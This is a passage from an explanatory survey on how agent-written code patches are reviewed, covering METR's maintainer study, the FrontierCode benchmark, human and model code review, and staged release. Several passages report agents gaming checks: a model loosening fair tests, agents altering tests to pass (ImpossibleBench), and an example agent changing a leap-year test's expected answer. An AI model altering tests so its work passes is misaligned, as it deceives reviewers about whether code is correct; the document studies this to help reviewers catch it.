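For its March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human reference fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told who had written it.

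The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The two gaps together show how many passing patches fell short. Let A be the average benchmark score and M the average share of tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge:

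A − M = 34.9

A − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives M as about 23% and A as about 58%. Maintainers would therefore merge about 39% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human fixes. The first rate is 58% of the second, so about four in ten passing patches fall short even after the adjustment. METR's summary gives that share as roughly half.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue, contained bugs or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejection rate is not the share of patches that were wrong. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more substantive faults in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the failures were due to code quality alone, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet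 mainly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS, which ignore style, rejected about 20% of accepted patches, so a good part of METR's gap plausibly concerns style.

Minor objections do not explain all of the gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable. When it counted every patch more than 80% of the way there as a success, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, although about 85% of the human fixes met that threshold.

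The adjusted gap also varied between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the project's effect on the gap there cannot be separated from the reviewer's.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after review, as human developers usually do. The maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, though they knew the patches had passed tests. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old.

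In METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. The researchers roughly estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work, on tasks that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, which suggests that the passing code still saved time.

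### FrontierCode: grading for a merge

Maintainers cannot review every new model's patches by hand. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that tries to capture their judgement in advance. It comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote its first 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the criteria that a patch must meet:

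- Hidden tests check the new behaviour. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to names and wording that the agent chose.
- Commands run the project's build, style checks and existing tests.
- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they have to fail.
- A scope check limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model judges readability and fit with the rest of the code.

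Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the points.

Adapting the tests should prevent them from rejecting code for not using a function name that nobody could have guessed, a fault that auditors found in SWE-bench Verified. But a model that edits a test may loosen it too far, and Aggarwal and Hu saw a model do this to tests that had been fair.

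A blocker can concern code that works today. In one C++ task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line will go there. A FrontierCode score therefore reflects both present faults and likely future ones.

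To look for false passes, each task's author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a wrong solution accepted. The author also writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria reject it, and Devin searches for further loopholes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-bench Pro in one place and 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks in another, which is a different claim. Outsiders cannot check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI rates that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

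Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks in October and put more weight on thoroughness. If a request reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the human-written change the project had merged, and audits of the merged versions often found missed edge cases.

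| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% on version 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of its patches that maintainers would accept is at least as high as the score, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points. If acceptable patches earned 80% of the points on average, a score of 49.1% would mean that 61% of all patches were acceptable.

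Cognition sells coding tools and has an interest in how this benchmark ranks them, but its own model, SWE-2, dropped from third to sixth among the eight models compared when version 2.0 replaced the earlier version. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026), and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The benefit of that training carried over to the new version, which suggests that SWE-2 did not drop because Cognition had fitted it to the old one.

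### How much review agents' patches receive

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Much of this difference comes from the projects themselves. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% of those on people's pull requests. The rest included brief approvals and detailed criticism. Maintainers can also read a patch without commenting, so the actual review rate is probably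 higher.

Who reviews the code may matter more than how often it is reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests and 30.5% of its human ones without human review. But the only person to examine an agent's pull request was most often the one who had started the agent. Because that person did not write the code, they may notice mistakes an author would miss, but they may also repeat oversights from their own request. For example, someone who forgot about century years when asking for a leap-year function may forget them again when checking it.

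Generated code seems to take people longer to review. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Agents' pull requests are often rejected for reasons other than faulty work. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests from popular projects. In 126 (36%), a failed check or a reviewer's comment showed that the agent's work was at fault. Another 110 (31%) were duplicates, had been superseded by other changes, had gone inactive or were closed for similar reasons. The remaining 117 (33%) had no visible reason for rejection. Among rejections with a visible reason, just over half were the agent's fault.

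They also read 364 merged pull requests. In 79% of these, nobody visibly asked for a revision or added a correction. The agent revised its work in response to reviewers' comments in 28 cases, and reviewers added their own commits in another 28. These changes commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings and project conventions. Visible review in this sample seldom corrected what the code did, which is consistent with the undeclared changes in behaviour that Qi and colleagues found in merged speed-ups.

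### Language models as reviewers

Since people have limited time, many teams have a second model review the first one's code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles, and each then reviewed its own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer saw the puzzle and the draft but could not run any code, and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

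| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Review made GPT-5.5's code much better, did nothing for Claude's when Claude reviewed itself, and made Claude's worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed it. A short calculation explains why the same step can help or harm. Let w be the share of drafts that are wrong, r the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and b the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Review raises the number of correct programs only if

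w × r > (1 − w) × b

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 30% of the wrong ones (r) and broke about 12% of the correct ones (b). At those rates, review helps only if more than 29% of the drafts are wrong, and fewer than 9% were. The 30% is a rough estimate because only ten drafts were wrong. But the inequality holds for any reviewer that can change code, so a reviewer can do net harm once the writer is good enough, even if the reviewer has not become worse.

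One way to limit the harm is to let the reviewing model report faults but not edit the code, and to require, for each fault, a test that the draft fails. Someone still has to check that the test's expected answer is correct. Xiang and colleagues did not try this arrangement.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judge correct code to have failed its requirements. Asking them for explanations and proposed fixes can make these false alarms worse. A team that receives many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

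A model can recognise many of its own errors. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 wrong drafts on a second reading, and Claude, the stronger model on these puzzles, fixed only five more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether using a different model as reviewer helps. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

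The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Opus 4.6 also had no particular reason to overlook planted errors, as it might have with errors caused by its own misunderstanding. The records are incomplete too. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and the other same-model records contain no raw model output. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors, so code can still be wrong when two models report no errors.

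Studies of real projects provide less evidence about faults. Duma and colleagues cite an analysis of over 22,000 AI review comments on GitHub, in which comments with a concrete code suggestion more often led to a change. This doesn't show whether the changes made the code more correct. They also cite studies in which AI reviewers saved some manual effort but added comments and did not make reviews faster.

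Shopify has argued for spending more on reviewing code than on generating it. This is one company's opinion, and the figures from Xiang and colleagues only partly support it. A draft by GPT-5.5 cost $0.19 per puzzle. Claude's review cost more, about $0.25, but raised the success rate from 72% to 90%. However, Claude writing alone reached 91% for $0.23, about half the combined cost. Extra review may be worth more in a large codebase, where even a strong model misses requirements, than on these short, clearly specified puzzles.

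### What to ask for before merging

Small patches are easier to read and undo, and they shorten the search when something breaks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies in which projects merged larger agent pull requests less often; one found this for every agent it examined. This does not prove that splitting up a task makes the code more correct, because large changes often belong to harder tasks. Regressions can also accumulate over twenty small changes, as the experiments on repeated changes showed.

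It helps to read changes to the tests before the code. Suppose an agent simplifies the leap-year function to divisibility by 4 and edits the test for 2100 to expect a leap year. The function looks tidy and all the tests pass, but a reviewer who starts with the tests sees that an expected answer has changed and can ask which part of the request called for it. In a 2019 experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 93 developers, those who read the tests first found more faults in the tests and about as many in the main code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems. Agents did not write the patches in that experiment, but they sometimes alter tests to get a pass, as ImpossibleBench showed, so reading the tests first is more useful when reviewing their work.

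New tests should fail on the old code, as FrontierCode requires, because a test that passes both before and after a bug fix doesn't show that the fix works.

When an agent claims a speed-up, a reviewer can ask for a command that builds the old and new versions, runs them on stated inputs and prints both times. The reviewer should then run it, preferably with an input the agent did not choose. The claim alone is poor evidence, as Qi and colleagues' re-runs of fixes showed.

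The reviewer should also ask which inputs the fast path excludes and what happens to them. The table of stored leap years excludes every year outside 2000 to 2030. The binary search in java-util excludes any map whose keys are out of order, so the question would have exposed wrong results too. Such exclusions appeared often enough in the optimisation experiments to justify the question, but the experiments did not test whether asking it prevents bad merges.

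A second approver who did not write the request can review code that handles payments, access rights or stored data, or that many other functions call. As with independent tests, someone who starts from the requirements may notice what the first person overlooked. For agents' code, the case for a second approver rests on custom and this reasoning. The studies of pull requests compare how often projects merged approved changes, not whether those changes had fewer faults. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many open-source projects now permit AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and a person to take responsibility.

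### Releasing gradually and rolling back

Some faults will pass every check, so companies that run online services often send a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a patch fails on one request in 10,000. A full release causes about 100 failures on the first day. A release to 1% of traffic causes about one, and the chance of seeing at least one is

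1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The small release therefore limits the damage but has a 37% chance of missing the fault on the first day. Raising the share in steps, to 10% and then to everyone, can reveal rarer faults while most users still have the old version.

This works only for failures that somebody notices. A crash raises an alarm, but a wrong covariance or a wrong answer for 2100 looks like any other result. A team can catch these errors by sending copies of real requests to both versions and comparing the answers, much as Kling did with the two versions of Ladybird's JavaScript code.

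Rolling back means returning to the previous version, which is quick if the team has kept it ready to run. It restores the code but not the data. If a site released the faulty Django patch that changed how session data is encoded and then rolled it back, the old code could not read the sessions saved in the meantime. Before releasing a patch that changes stored data, a team therefore needs a backup or a tested way to convert the data back. Rollback, like gradual release, is standard practice in software operations. The case for using it with agents' code rests on that practice and on the arithmetic above, not on a trial that measures the benefit.
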